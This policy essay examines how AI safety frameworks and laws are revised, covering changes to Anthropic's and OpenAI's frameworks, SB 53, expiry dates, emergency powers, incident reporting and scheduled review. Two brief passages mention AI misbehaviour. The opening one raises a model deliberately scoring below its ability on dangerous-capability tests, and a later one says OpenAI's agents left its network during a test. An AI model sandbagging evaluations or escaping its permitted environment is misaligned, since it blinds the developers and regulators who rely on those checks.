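Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 100 on some test, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the safeguard takes four months to build. The developer has to start building when the model scores 80 (100 − 5 × 4). If progress speeds up to 10 points a month, a developer who starts at 80 will reach the danger level after two months, with the safeguard only half built. It should have started at 60. A commitment to start at a fixed score therefore fails when progress speeds up, unless somebody revises that score. It also fails if the model deliberately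 scores below its ability on the test.

Karnofsky did not expect the first commitments to be good. He wanted companies to start with rough versions and improve them, and governments to turn the best ones into law. The companies' frameworks are therefore a useful test of whether imperfect early rules improve with use.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their frameworks

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 with heightened safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with them so that it no longer covered theft of the model's weights by some employees. In February 2026 it removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Its leaders argued that if one careful company stopped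 while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework in a similar way. The first version, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version simplified the risk levels and stopped tracking persuasion as one of the main dangers. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must publicly announce the adjustment and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

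Some of these changes were reasonable corrections. Perhaps no company can stop every possible insider, and a promise to do so has little value if nobody believes it. But the clauses about competitors create the kind of shared weakness that defeats layers of safeguards. If each company may relax its rules when another does, the least careful developer can loosen the rules for all of them, possibly just when the models become dangerous.

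Companies have tightened their rules too, usually after an alarming incident. OpenAI added stricter controls on internal testing after the Hugging Face attack. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has already taken. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, one step is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

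Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one the company has adopted. The difference roughly measures how much competition weakens a voluntary rule. It may also reflect caution about a new procedure, since Anthropic could lengthen the wait later.

State law now makes it harder for a large developer to weaken its framework quietly. Under SB 53, the developer can still make a material change, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

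### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, so it is an obvious safeguard against lasting mistakes. Its effect depends on who benefits when the rule expires. The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act would have returned power to the states unless Congress acted, so people who wanted to keep states out would have had to make their case again. If a testing requirement expired after three years, companies that disliked it would only have to keep Congress from voting.

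Expiry dates therefore suit bans that rest on thin evidence and laws that stop other governments from acting, but they are a poor fit for protections against catastrophe. Bullock thought the rest of the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that its override of state laws made the whole bill harmful as written. AI could change drastically during the three years in which states would be unable to act.

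### Phased duties

Starting with a few duties and adding more gives a regulator time to learn. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* would have the government check frontier models itself at first, then gradually pass the work to approved private firms if a healthy market for them develops. The government would always keep the power to step in. Starting with government checks makes sense because there are few developers to check. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as effective as the agency's staff and tools allow.

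The EU scheduled its harder duties last and then postponed them, which shows the risk of that order. The Commission had first proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were, but the EU chose fixed dates instead. A start date that depends on readiness avoids imposing duties that companies cannot yet meet, but it rewards anyone who can slow the preparations, including companies, which help write the standards.

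Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, wants a competitive market of private verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", he said in a statement published by Capitol Releases. A market could adapt faster than a statute, but developers might choose the most lenient verifier.

### Emergency powers

An emergency power lets a regulator act when the ordinary rules turn out to have a gap, and it can take effect before the standards are ready. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the version in the SAFE AI Act as targeted authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. This authority would be the main protection during the bill's 18-month delay.

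The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that a government can use such a power and reverse itself within weeks. A better version would require the government to give reasons and let the company appeal, and orders would expire unless officials renewed them with evidence. Automatic expiry is safer for these orders than for a testing requirement, because officials who still saw a danger could renew an order without a vote in Congress.

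But emergency powers are useless against a danger nobody has noticed. The Commerce Department could not have stopped OpenAI's test in July 2026, because OpenAI itself did not know that its agents had left the network. An order also cannot recall an open-weight model after its release.

### Reporting duties

Regulators can hardly correct a rule unless they hear about its failures. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that the duty depends on how officials read a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the EU about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. It wants the EU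 to interpret the duty according to its purpose and to give companies more reason to report voluntarily.

A broad definition would add little work, because an official could review a harmless report in an afternoon. But if a company doesn't report a warning like those OpenAI had in May, the regulator loses the chance to act before the next one. Reporting duties are also the early rules least likely to do lasting damage, because they don't block products and a government can drop them if they prove useless.

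### Scheduled review

A rule reviewed on a fixed date stays in force while officials examine it, so the protection remains if they do nothing. California's yearly review of definitions works this way, and the European Commission must consider each year whether to change its lists of banned and high-risk uses. A year between reviews may be too long for compute thresholds, but a regulator could also hold a review whenever a serious incident occurs or a new training method changes what a given amount of computing power can do.

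Reviews often end in a report that nobody acts on, and they have more effect if the reviewer can change the rules. Congress could write a safeguard's purpose into law, such as preventing models from giving novices working help with a biological weapon, and let a regulator revise the tests and thresholds within limits. It could allow the regulator to tighten a requirement quickly on early evidence, but demand a public explanation and an outside opinion before loosening one. That would make safeguards harder to weaken while still allowing corrections. It would also keep overly strict rules in place longer, which is acceptable for pandemics and loss of control but probably not for software that sorts job applications.
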